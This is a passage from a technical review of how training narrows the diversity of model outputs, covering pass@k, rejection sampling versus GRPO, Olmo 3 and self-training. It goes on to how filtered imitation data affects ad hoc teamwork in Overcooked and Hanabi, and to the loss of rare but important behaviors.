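Average pass@1 can hide a loss of diversity that shows up at pass@k. Suppose one model answers each of two problems correctly half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%. At pass@8, the first model reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%.

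In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out that pass@k, for a given k, depends only on p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. A model with ten correct methods and a model with one therefore have the same pass@k if they are right equally often. Pass@k can show that a model has stopped solving some problems, but not that it solves the others in fewer ways.

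Majority voting takes the most common final answer among several responses. As in the earlier chess example, scattered errors rarely win the vote, but a shared error wins if it is more common than the correct answer. For a given p, pass@k is the same whether the errors are scattered or shared.

Voting therefore works better when the wrong answers vary. Correct solutions that reach the same final answer count as identical votes, so variety among them doesn't help directly.

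### Learning only from correct responses

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared rejection sampling with reinforcement learning methods that also learn from wrong answers. They used about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling four responses to each of 1,024 problems per round. Their rejection-sampling method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), samples responses from the current model and trains it on the correct ones. An improved version, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model since it produced the responses and limits how much each update can change it.

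The main comparison was with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each response against the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, a single correct response among four gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

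The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. Reinforce is a simpler method that raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. Reinforce-Rej does the same but skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

| Method | Learns from wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
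| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell much faster. Its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model with low entropy rarely generates new lines of reasoning, so it produces fewer new solutions to learn from.

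They tested this explanation on the LLaMA model by letting RAFT++ raise the probability of a token by up to 28% per round of updates instead of 20%. This kept entropy steadier, and the model did better late in training even though it still learned only from correct responses. The result supports the explanation, but allowing larger updates could also have helped in other ways.

When Xiong and colleagues removed different kinds of prompts from Reinforce, the largest gain came from dropping those with only wrong responses. Neither dropping prompts with only correct responses nor dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, helped much. RAFT already ignores prompts with no correct response, so dropping them can't be why GRPO overtook it. The remaining difference is that GRPO learns from errors on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds.

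The loss of entropy had reduced accuracy only slightly by the end of these experiments, when GRPO led RAFT++ by 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Xiong and colleagues did not measure pass@k or the variety of correct solutions, so part of the drop in entropy could come from the models making fewer errors.

### Conflicting results on diversity

Rath and colleagues compared the same two approaches on a smaller scale and found the opposite effect on diversity. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,500 GSM8K problems. For rejection sampling, they drew eight responses to each problem and kept only the shortest correct one. The table shows the results on 100 other problems, with 32 responses to each.

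| Measure | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy per token | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Distinct three-word sequences in correct solutions | 51% | 44% |
| pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.9% |

The changes in entropy and distinct answers had the same sign in all three training runs of each method. But every GSM8K problem has one correct answer, so a less accurate model tends to give more distinct answers. When Rath and colleagues looked only at wrong responses, most of the gap between the methods disappeared.

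The wording of correct solutions is better evidence because errors can't affect it. The gap between the two trained models on this measure was about 15%, and it barely changed when the researchers cut all solutions to the same length. However, a model can word one method in many ways, and the comparison did not include the starting model.

This variety did not show up in pass@32, which was nearly the same for both methods. Rejection sampling also made pass@1 slightly lower than the starting model's. On harder problems from another test, it lowered pass@1, pass@2 and pass@4 by 3 to 3.5 points, while GRPO made no clear difference.

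Rath and colleagues may have reached a different result from Xiong and colleagues because they trained their models less. Xiong and colleagues trained larger models over many rounds and more than doubled their accuracy, while Rath and colleagues went through 1,500 problems once and got no improvement from rejection sampling. The studies also used different starting models, so this explanation is a guess. Filter strictness doesn't explain the difference, because keeping only the shortest correct response is stricter than keeping every correct one and should have narrowed behavior more.

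In Chaudhry's experiment, rejection sampling worked better with fresh samples. After both methods trained on the same set of puzzles, GRPO was 10.9 points more accurate on new puzzles than rejection sampling with responses drawn once from the starting model. Three rounds of rejection sampling, each with new responses from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap. GRPO took new samples 300 times, learned from errors, and used more responses, and each of these differences may have contributed to the remaining gap.

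None of Chaudhry's six main training setups increased the share of puzzles that the model could solve in 64 attempts. The starting model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference too small to be reliable with 100 puzzles. Both methods mainly raised the chance of success on a single attempt. The results in *Phantom Gains* (2026) are consistent with this. Every problem that its self-trained models newly solved on the first try was one the original model could already solve in repeated attempts, though only nine problems provided informative evidence.

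A higher pass@1 may not mean better reasoning. Chaudhry trained one model with a reward for stating an explicit final answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy on sampled responses rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, compared with 51% to 54% after rejection sampling. Training with the same reward slightly lowered accuracy when the model always chose its most probable next token.

### Diversity through the training of Olmo 3

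Karouzos and colleagues followed diversity through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released both the training data and the intermediate versions. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization and story writing. The versions belong to three lines:

- Think first imitates about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models.
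- Instruct starts from the first trained version of Think and imitates about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning.
- RL-Zero skips imitation and goes straight to reinforcement learning.

After imitation, Think and Instruct go through direct preference optimization (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the final answers to a prompt differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

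| Line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Imitating two teachers reduced diversity more than imitating many sources. Instruct started from the narrower Think model but regained some of the diversity Think had lost. By the end of training, Think and Instruct were almost equally diverse. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but may not affect its final level.

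Asking Think to answer without writing out its reasoning lowered its accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a programming test, but left its diversity about the same on nearly every task. The loss of diversity therefore came from what the model had learned, not only from the reasoning format.

The share of the total loss that was narrowing among good behaviors, measured using only correct answers, varied by task. It was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On two programming tests, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The HumanEval figure may be too low because it comes from a measure of meaning designed for sentences. In a separate comparison of program structure, Think's correct HumanEval programs were quite alike.

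Majority voting with 16 responses improved the original model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. But Think had little room to improve, because it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the original model. Even with voting, the original model was less accurate than Think was with a single response.

A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without written reasoning and an RL-Zero model both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Voting counts only final answers, so the RL-Zero model probably gained more because its errors were also more scattered.

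Lost variety also limited the gain from repeated attempts at programming problems. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

A judge model chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the original model's more than 97% of the time, though they were 63% less diverse. This tradeoff benefits a reader who wants one good story but may not benefit someone who asks for twenty different ones.

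The study compares data sources and training stages but does not vary a quality cutoff. The sources also differ in more than their number, including whether they contain reasoning. The study therefore shows that data with the same general purpose can produce quite different losses of diversity, but not how much a stricter filter would remove.

### Whether the data or the loss is responsible

If models become narrow because they imitate narrow data, training on varied data should make them more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with human data. They measured diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

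C(π) = Σ π(a)²

The inverse of the collision probability is the effective number of answers with q = 2. They then divided the model's collision probability by that of the people it was imitating. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as those people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers.

The researchers trained four models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. In a second test, the researchers trained the models on human-written programs. Two models started out more varied than the human programmers and two less varied, and all four moved toward the human level.

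Small datasets sometimes made things worse. The model that started closest to the human level on the surveys first became much more uniform, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one of them, and recovered only with more data. Skobelev and colleagues explain such errors by dividing the average deviation into three parts:

average ratio − 1 = (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

p is the list of true answer probabilities, b is the model's average error in each, and the variance measures how much the learned probabilities differ between training runs. The first two parts always make the model look less diverse. The third can be positive or negative, and is negative if the model gives too little probability to common answers.

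The variance part reflects the finite-sample loss described earlier, which narrows behavior even without systematic error. If people choose two answers equally often and a model copies the exact frequencies in two random examples, its average collision probability is 0.75, which is 1.5 times the human value of 0.5. The same problem arises when a developer keeps only one or two responses per prompt, although a real model can also learn from similar prompts.

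With more data, the error shrinks. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where q is the model's distribution. For two equally common answers and a KL divergence of 0.01, the model must have at least 1.67 effective answers out of 2. This says little about rare behavior, since completely removing an answer that 1% of people give changes the ratio by only about 2%.

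These results are strong evidence that the imitation loss does not reduce diversity by itself. With enough examples, the model becomes about as varied as its data. But if the data were filtered, adding more only makes the model match the filtered distribution more closely. In the programming test, for example, all the human programs had passed a correctness check, and the researchers did not compare them with the rejected ones.

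Self-generated data also differ from human data because new samples from the model can only reflect what it already does, while a survey can collect new answers from people who are more varied than the model. If an error in one round makes the model too narrow, the next round's data come from that narrower model.

The training method still matters. Olmo 3's Instruct line lost another 23% of its original diversity during DPO, which does not simply imitate its data. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy fell at different rates across training methods, even with the same problems and the same checker. The evidence therefore doesn't support attributing the loss of diversity to the data alone or to fine-tuning in general.

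### Repeated self-improvement

Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters repeatedly judge their own answers to GSM8K problems and train on the ones they accepted. Within two or three rounds, the accepted answers were hardly more accurate than the rest, so further filtering could barely improve the models. Larger models reached this point about as quickly as smaller ones.

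For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. The model became more reliable on many problems but stopped solving some it had occasionally solved before.

Whether pass@k fell at large k depended on the quality of the judge. The drop disappeared when Song and colleagues filtered with the true answers, but it returned when they used a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, because even the stronger judge accepted some wrong answers and the smaller model converged on them.

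For example, suppose 10% of a model's responses to a hard problem are correct, 30% share a tempting wrong answer, and the rest are obvious errors. The judge accepts 40% of the correct responses, 80% of the tempting ones, and 10% of the obvious errors.

| Rounds | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other errors | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 81% |
| 1 | 12% | 71% | 18% | 87% |
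| 2 | 7% | 90% | 3% | 71% |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 0.4% | 48% |

The first round looks like an improvement because the obvious errors disappear. In each later round, the correct answer becomes less common. The model's average pass@1 may still keep rising if it improves on easier problems.

The test with true answers shows only that the model did not become less able to find an answer. It does not show that a perfect checker preserves all useful variety, because a model that found five correct methods at the start and one at the end could have the same pass@k throughout.

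Some methods reward variety during selection. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses the term "selection-induced diversity collapse" for the narrowing that results when a model repeatedly learns from its own selected outputs. Its method, EVOL-RL, uses the majority answer to judge correctness but gives more credit to responses that differ from others in the same group. In experiments, this improved reasoning and preserved more correct alternatives, including when the majority was wrong.

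### Tests of different acceptance thresholds

No experiment from 2026 appears to both vary the acceptance threshold in rejection sampling and measure variety among correct responses. The closest studies each do only part of this.

Song and colleagues varied the cutoff for keeping answers but measured only the accuracy of the answers kept. When a model scored responses by its probability that they were correct, a stricter cutoff helped up to a point and then became less useful. When the model wrote out its reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10, accuracy kept improving as the cutoff rose. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose a moderate cutoff with the first scoring method and the strictest with the second.

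*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) has a suitable design for measuring the effect of stricter filtering. It keeps 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training examples and compares each subset with a random one of the same size. But it selects examples by difficulty instead of quality, and it tests models on multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for different correct responses.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) adds quality filters one at a time. Training on all generated samples improved accuracy by 5.2 points over the original model, checking the answers added 2.7 points, and requiring answers to agree added another 2.3. Requiring agreement could remove unusual correct solutions, but the paper reports only accuracy.

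*No Model Required* (2026) does measure diversity. In each of six rounds, a model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. One version chose the 40 at random, and another chose them using an estimate of how unpredictable the text was. By the sixth round, the second version produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than the random one. A third version, which used a language model's own estimate of unpredictability, produced 7% more than the random one, which was not a clear difference. Because all three versions kept half the documents, the 42% gain came from which documents the filter chose.

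## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

A language model usually answers alone, but a cook in a shared kitchen can only do well if the partner's actions fit. Researchers therefore test team policies in two ways. A policy's self-play score is the average team score when copies of it fill every seat. A cross-play score is the average when it plays with a different policy or with a person. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, arrange both kinds of score in a cross-play matrix:

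Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

J is the expected team score when policies i and j play together, so the self-play scores lie on the diagonal. ("Self-play" is also the name of a training method in which an agent practices with copies of itself.)

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar partners, without prior agreement or joint training. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from zero-shot coordination, in which the partners trained separately but with the same algorithm. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may have learned in any way, as people do.

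### Perfect with copies, poor with strangers

Two cooks who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep right or both keep left. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to explain why a good partner must be able to switch conventions. Suppose 80% of contributors keep right, and a pair earns 10 points for a match and 2 for a mismatch, as in the earlier kitchen examples.

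A clone trained on all contributors picks a side at random, in the same proportions as the contributors. If a filter removes the minority who keep left, the clone always keeps right. The table also includes an adaptable policy that watches its partner before choosing, which lowers its score by 1 point.

| Policy | With a copy | With someone who keeps right | With someone who keeps left | Average with the original contributors |
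|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of everyone | 7.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Clone of the majority | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Adaptable policy | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The filtered clone coordinates perfectly with copies of itself and fails with anyone who keeps left. It still does better with the average contributor than the unfiltered clone, which chooses a side at random and so often mismatches its partner. Removing the minority from the data would lower the average score only if more than half of future partners kept left. The larger drawback, as with the counterclockwise cooks earlier, is that a policy can no longer learn from the data how to adapt to a partner.

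The adaptable policy has the lowest self-play score because two copies wait for each other. Sriraman and colleagues saw this kind of deadlock in a simulated factory task where every convention was equally good. An earlier training method averaged about 88 on a normalized scale with partners that each followed one fixed convention, but about 9 with partners that could follow several. Self-play scores can therefore rank policies in the opposite order from cross-play scores, and tests with copies, like those of EV2BC, can't detect this.

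### How filtering could cause the failure

Filtering can remove a convention, as in the corridor, and, depending on the unit of filtering, it can also remove experience with weak partners. If pairs form at random and a contributor filter keeps the top half, about half of the remaining trajectories show a retained cook working with a rejected one. If it keeps the top tenth, about nine in ten do. In both cases, the data still contain many examples of good cooks coping with weak ones.

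A trajectory filter removes many of these examples because a weak partner lowers the team's score. A contributor filter loses them too if strong players mostly play with each other, as they often do in online communities.

Weak partners also create situations that strong pairs rarely meet. They leave onions on the wrong counter, stand in doorways or stop halfway through a job. A policy that helps a slow partner in a tidy kitchen may still fail in a cluttered one. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network's actions can be arbitrarily bad in situations far from its training data. Gessler and colleagues found that poor coverage of situations in training caused most failures with unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked, which suggests that this problem is common.

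### Removing weak partners from training

Strouse and colleagues ran the closest controlled experiment, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so that they could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at three points: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learned by trial and error to cooperate with all 96 saved versions, which stayed fixed.

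In one variant, the new agent practiced only with the 32 fully trained versions. In another, those 32 also differed in neural network design. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode across five kitchens. The human-like partner was a policy trained to imitate recordings of people.

| Test partner | All 96 versions | Fully trained only | Fully trained, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
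| Human-like model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied trained agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the less-trained partners from the pool cut deliveries by 56% with the human-like model, 38% with the varied agents and 88% with the random ones. The 88% drop is the least surprising, since the full pool included untrained agents much like those in the test. The drop with the human-like model is more informative because neither version of the new agent had practiced with human data.

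Varying the networks recovered between 29% and 40% of the loss, so variety among skilled partners helped but did not replace experience with unskilled ones. When the pool included the less-trained versions, varying the networks did not improve results further.

Strouse and colleagues also tested the agents with 114 people, and again the agent that had practiced only with fully trained partners delivered fewer soups. People moved much less than agents trained by self-play usually do. An agent trained only with partners that keep moving may wait forever for someone to clear a corridor. One participant noticed that some partners walked around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

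The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of selection, because dropping the less-trained versions also cut the pool from 96 partners to 32, and no variant used a random 32 of the 96. But the variant with different networks also had 32 partners and did better, so the number of partners can't fully explain the results.

A bigger limitation is that the new agent trained with these partners rather than imitating them. An agent that learns by trial and error can discover how to work around a partner who stands still, whereas a policy cloned from that partner's recordings would learn to stand still. The experiment supports the idea that lack of experience with weak partners can ruin teamwork, but does not prove that filtering causes this in a cloned policy.

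The result applies more directly to Carroll and colleagues' two-stage method, in which a developer trains one agent to imitate people and then trains a second agent to cooperate with the first. If the developer first filters the recordings to top contributors, the second agent will practice only with an imitation of skilled people, much like the agent that practiced only with fully trained partners.

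### Experts and beginners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. The highest score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets zero. Players rely heavily on conventions, because a hint such as "this card is red" may mean "play it now" to one person and "don't throw it away" to another.

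Hu and colleagues used about 240,000 unfiltered two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. The average score in the training games was 15.88. They cloned a policy from these games and used reinforcement learning to train a baseline agent to cooperate with it. Their main agent, piKL3, trained with models of players at several skill levels, stayed close to human play, and looked ahead during the game to avoid serious mistakes.

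They then recruited 56 people, who each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Random usernames hid the players' identities.

| Participant's skill | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (17 people) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

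The experts were excellent with each other and much worse with everyone else. Beginners make more mistakes with any partner, but the agents played with the same beginners and scored more than 5 points higher than the experts. The agents' leads with beginners and intermediate players are suggestive at best, because with so few games they are all smaller than two standard errors. The experts' advantage with other experts is clearer, at least over the baseline.

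Hu and colleagues suggest that experts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which makes them predictable to each other. They add that their data contained few experts because those players tend to use other sites. The agents therefore outscored the human experts only when playing with the kinds of players common in the data.

A policy cloned only from the experts might have the same difficulty with beginners as the experts did, but the study did not test this. Neither agent was a plain clone, and both used unfiltered data.

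The baseline averaged 23.2 with the cloned policy it had practiced with, but only 16.7 with the participants. Human-like models are imperfect test partners because an agent can learn to exploit patterns in a model's behavior that real people don't share.

### Data from one expert community

Dizdarević and colleagues built their challenge from a very different collection of Hanabi games, 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. All the games follow the H-group conventions, a documented collection of strategies that the site's players learn and combine. The dataset therefore selects players by community and convention rather than by personal score.

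The two-player games average 23.09 points, about 7 more than the BoardGameArena games. The lowest score is 1, so the collection contains no game in which a team made three mistakes and lost all its points. With so many games, the absence of such losses is unlikely to be chance, but the researchers don't explain it.

Training on stronger players' games did not produce a higher-scoring clone. Two policies cloned from the two-player games averaged 19.6 and 19.0 when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 19.7 for the clone that Hu and colleagues trained on the weaker players. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and the second dataset was more than twice as large.

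The expert clones lost all their points in 11% and 18% of games. In their other games, they averaged 22.1 and 23.0, close to the people they imitated. Most of the shortfall therefore came from games where they lost all their points, which fits the idea that the clones could not handle situations outside their data. With three players, the clones lost all their points in 76% and 66% of games, while humans averaged 22.9.

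One of these clones played unreliably, but its team averaged 18.9 when its partners were two stronger agents that followed the same conventions, compared with 7.2 in a team of three copies. The stronger agents made two-thirds of the moves, which explains part of the gain. But their skill could not make up for a lack of shared conventions. When they played with an agent that had drifted away from human conventions, the team averaged only 6.9.

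These stronger agents serve as the challenge's test partners. Dizdarević and colleagues made them by having the clones practice with copies of themselves and penalizing them for straying from human play. In the two-player game, this reduced complete failures to at most 0.1%. Entrants may use 1,858 two-player games from the same community, all with scores of at least 13. Their agents then play 1,000 games with the test partners.

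| Method | Human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Public games | 2.1 |
| FCP | None | 14.0 |
| Agent trained to cooperate with a clone | Public games | 19.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, which avoids arbitrary conventions | None | 21.0 |
| Agent trained to cooperate with a clone | Full collection | 22.6 |

The cloned policy failed even though its data came from good players. It had too few games to learn from, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of selecting good players. FCP did much worse here than in Overcooked, though the researchers trained only one such agent. A varied set of practice partners may not include the conventions that people use in a more complicated game.

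A high score in this challenge shows that an agent can play with one community. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that its players have many styles because they mix and adapt the H-group strategies. But an agent that does well with these players could still fail with a beginner who has never heard of these strategies.

### Partners who need different responses

Partners can differ in how they act or in what they need from a teammate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, tests for both. It finds a well-suited teammate for each partner, then swaps these teammates around. If scores fall, the partners need different responses. To test whether partners act differently, it trains a classifier to recognize each pair from its recorded behavior.

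The two tests can disagree. Two cooks who carry onions by different routes look different, but both may need a teammate to serve the soup. If they move in much the same way but only one ever fetches dishes, they need different teammates. *JaxAHT* also warns that a teammate's score may fall after a swap only because the teammate can't handle a slightly different partner.

When imitation data is filtered, what partners need from the policy matters more than how they act. A developer can't tell from the diversity measures described earlier whether a policy has lost a response it will need, so the developer has to test it with partners like the people the filter removed.

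Raw scores with such partners can mislead because a weak partner limits what any team can achieve. *JaxAHT* therefore divides the team's score by the best score known to be possible with that partner:

normalized score = J(policy, partner) / J(best response, partner)

An agent that earns 60 points with a slow cook, when at most 80 are possible, scores 75%. If it earns 120 points with a fast cook, when 200 are possible, it scores 60%, although it delivered twice as much soup.

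The best response to a given partner is hard to find. *JaxAHT* first estimated it by training an agent with only that partner, but some agents trained with varied partners scored higher with that partner. Training with varied partners can apparently help even when an agent will work with only one.

### Current methods

*JaxAHT* compared methods under controlled computing budgets in a foraging game, Overcooked and a small version of Hanabi. No method was best everywhere, but FCP was still among the three strongest overall. Methods that explicitly model the partner helped in Overcooked, where cooks take different roles. They made little difference in the foraging game and did markedly worse in the small version of Hanabi.

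Sriraman and colleagues studied training in which some conventions are rare among practice partners. They grouped the partners by convention and picked each group equally often, which raised the normalized score by up to 40% compared with training on the original, uneven mix. However, their test partners also followed all the conventions equally often. If nearly everyone used the most common convention, equal weighting could waste practice on conventions the agent would seldom meet.

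*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that identifies its partner's strategy during play. It groups recorded behavior into types, predicts what each type would do next, and gives more weight to the types whose predictions match the partner's actions. Suppose it considers two types equally likely, and the partner takes an action that has a probability of 0.6 under one type and 0.2 under the other. In a simple version of the calculation, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The agent then moves the weights slightly closer together so that it can adapt if the partner switches strategy.

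In a test with 119 people, this agent earned higher team scores than two other agents. But it can recognize only the types of partner in its training data, so it responds to a new type as it would to the nearest one it knows. If a filter has removed every cook who walks counterclockwise, the agent may respond to such a cook as if they walked clockwise.

The study closest to filtered imitation is Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They recorded agents learning to cooperate with 80 artificial partners in a harder version of Overcooked, then kept only the learning histories with good final scores and clear improvement, one-eighth of the recorded steps. They trained two kinds of model to predict actions from these histories, hoping the models would also adapt to new partners during play.

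The two models did not adapt to new partners. In familiar kitchens, they averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points with new partners, compared with 7.4 for an agent acting at random. Their scores stayed flat over repeated episodes with the same partner. In new kitchens, both scored below the random agent.

The filter may have contributed, but the main experiments don't compare filtered with unfiltered histories. All the practice partners were trained with reinforcement learning, while all the test partners in these experiments followed hand-written rules, which is a large change by itself. A third model, trained on the same data to maximize rewards, did no better, so imitation alone does not explain the poor results.

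The random agent's scores also show the need for a simple baseline. With the most self-sufficient partners, who did nearly all the work, it earned 35 to 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens, where the trained models earned 40.

### The case for copying skilled contributors

Filtering could also improve cooperation with strangers. Some people score well because they adjust to whoever they play with, and a contributor filter would favor them. In the earlier example with four cooks, a strict cutoff would keep only C, who can walk in either direction and is a better model for working with strangers than A or B.

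This works only if the contributors have played with varied partners, so that each Exchange Value is based on cross-play scores. If experts play only with experts, their scores don't measure how they play with beginners.

The Hanabi results do not show whether experts are less adaptable than other people, because Hu and colleagues did not pair beginners with each other or with intermediate players. The experts averaged 9.1 with beginners, which was low compared with the agents' average, but other human players might have done worse.

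Copying weak players also does not teach a policy to help them. Suppose a beginner leaves onions all over the counter and a skilled partner clears them away. A developer who wants a helpful policy needs the partner's trajectory, which shows how to deal with the mess, and a contributor filter keeps it. Adding the beginner's trajectory would mainly teach the policy to make such messes.

Practicing with weak partners can hurt even agents that learn by trial and error. In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, where each cook can do only part of the job, the strategy-identifying agent did worse than a simpler one, scoring 34 against 56 with one set of training partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* suggests that unhelpful partners kept the team from earning rewards, so the agent had little to learn from.

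The argument for filtering is weakest when a skilled contributor's success depends on partners who share a convention. Cooks A and B scored 10 together but 2 with D, and a policy would not learn to detect D's direction from A and B's recordings with each other.

### A test of filtering and cooperation

None of these studies filters human contributors at several cutoffs and then tests the cloned policies with strangers. A suitable experiment would start with recordings in which many people played with several different partners, and would train five policies by the same method:

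- one on all contributors
- one on the top 50%, and one on an equally large random selection of contributors
- one on the top 10%, and one on a random selection of that size

The random selections are size-matched controls of the kind described earlier. The policy trained on everyone needs no separate control.

Every policy would then play with four kinds of partner: its own copies, people the filter kept, people it rejected, and new people who contributed no data. All five policies should play with the same people to keep the comparison fair. The researchers could also score the new people afterwards with the same method, to show whether a policy struggles with weaker players in general or only with players it has not learned from.

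The table shows what each view predicts for the effect of selection, meaning the filtered policy's score minus that of its size-matched control.

| Partner | If filtering harms cooperation | If skilled contributors adapt better |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Zero or positive | Either sign |
| Retained contributors | Zero or positive | Positive |
| Rejected contributors | Negative | Positive |
| New people | Negative, mainly with those who would fall below the cutoff | Positive, even with those people |

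Results from pairing a policy with copies of itself can't decide between the two views. The clearest test is to pair it with rejected contributors. If the filtered policy and its same-size control do equally badly with them, while the policy trained on everyone does better, the problem is the smaller dataset. If filtering helps when the top 50% of contributors are kept but hurts when only the top 10% are, that would favor a moderate cutoff.

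The researchers would also need to record how failures begin. If partners repeatedly choose opposite sides, that suggests a lost convention. If a policy waits for a slow partner to finish a job, that suggests it has little experience with weak partners. If it fails only in situations far from its training data, poor coverage is the more likely cause. A comparison with a trajectory filter that keeps the same amount of data would also help, because that filter would remove many games with weak partners that the contributor filter keeps.

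Results from first games and later games should be reported separately because people also adapt to their partners. In Hu and colleagues' study, the baseline agent averaged 16.9 in single games with experts. In a second experiment, where experts played with it repeatedly and knew which agent they had, it averaged 21.2. The two experiments used different groups of experts, but some of the gain may have come from people learning the agent's habits.

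The test would require many games in Hanabi because scores vary between games with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 320 games per policy with each group of people, or 4,800 games for five policies and three groups. Having each person play with every policy would reduce that number. The test would take less time in Overcooked, where Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute episodes.

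## Loss of rare but important behaviors

Some behaviors are rarely needed but important when they are. A robot that drops a part has to pick it up again, a driver has to brake for a child who runs into the road, and a cook may have to move a wrong ingredient before a partner puts it in the pot. A policy that can't do these things will still seem to work most of the time.

Losing a rare behavior may barely change a policy's average score. Suppose an emergency arises in 1 of 200 episodes, and a policy that can't handle it loses 60 points each time. Its average falls by 0.3 points. If episode scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, a developer comparing it with a policy that can handle the emergency would need about 280,000 episodes per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If every test episode began with the emergency, about seven per policy would be enough.

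A filter that removes the behavior can appear to help. If it also adds 5 points to every ordinary episode, the overall average rises by about 4.7. The filter does more harm than good only if a mishandled emergency loses more than about 1,000 points, and a score that counts soups or finished tasks usually leaves out harms such as injuries.

### The chance that a behavior goes missing

If a behavior appears in 1 of 200 trajectories, the chance that n random trajectories contain no example of it is

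(1 − 1/200)ⁿ

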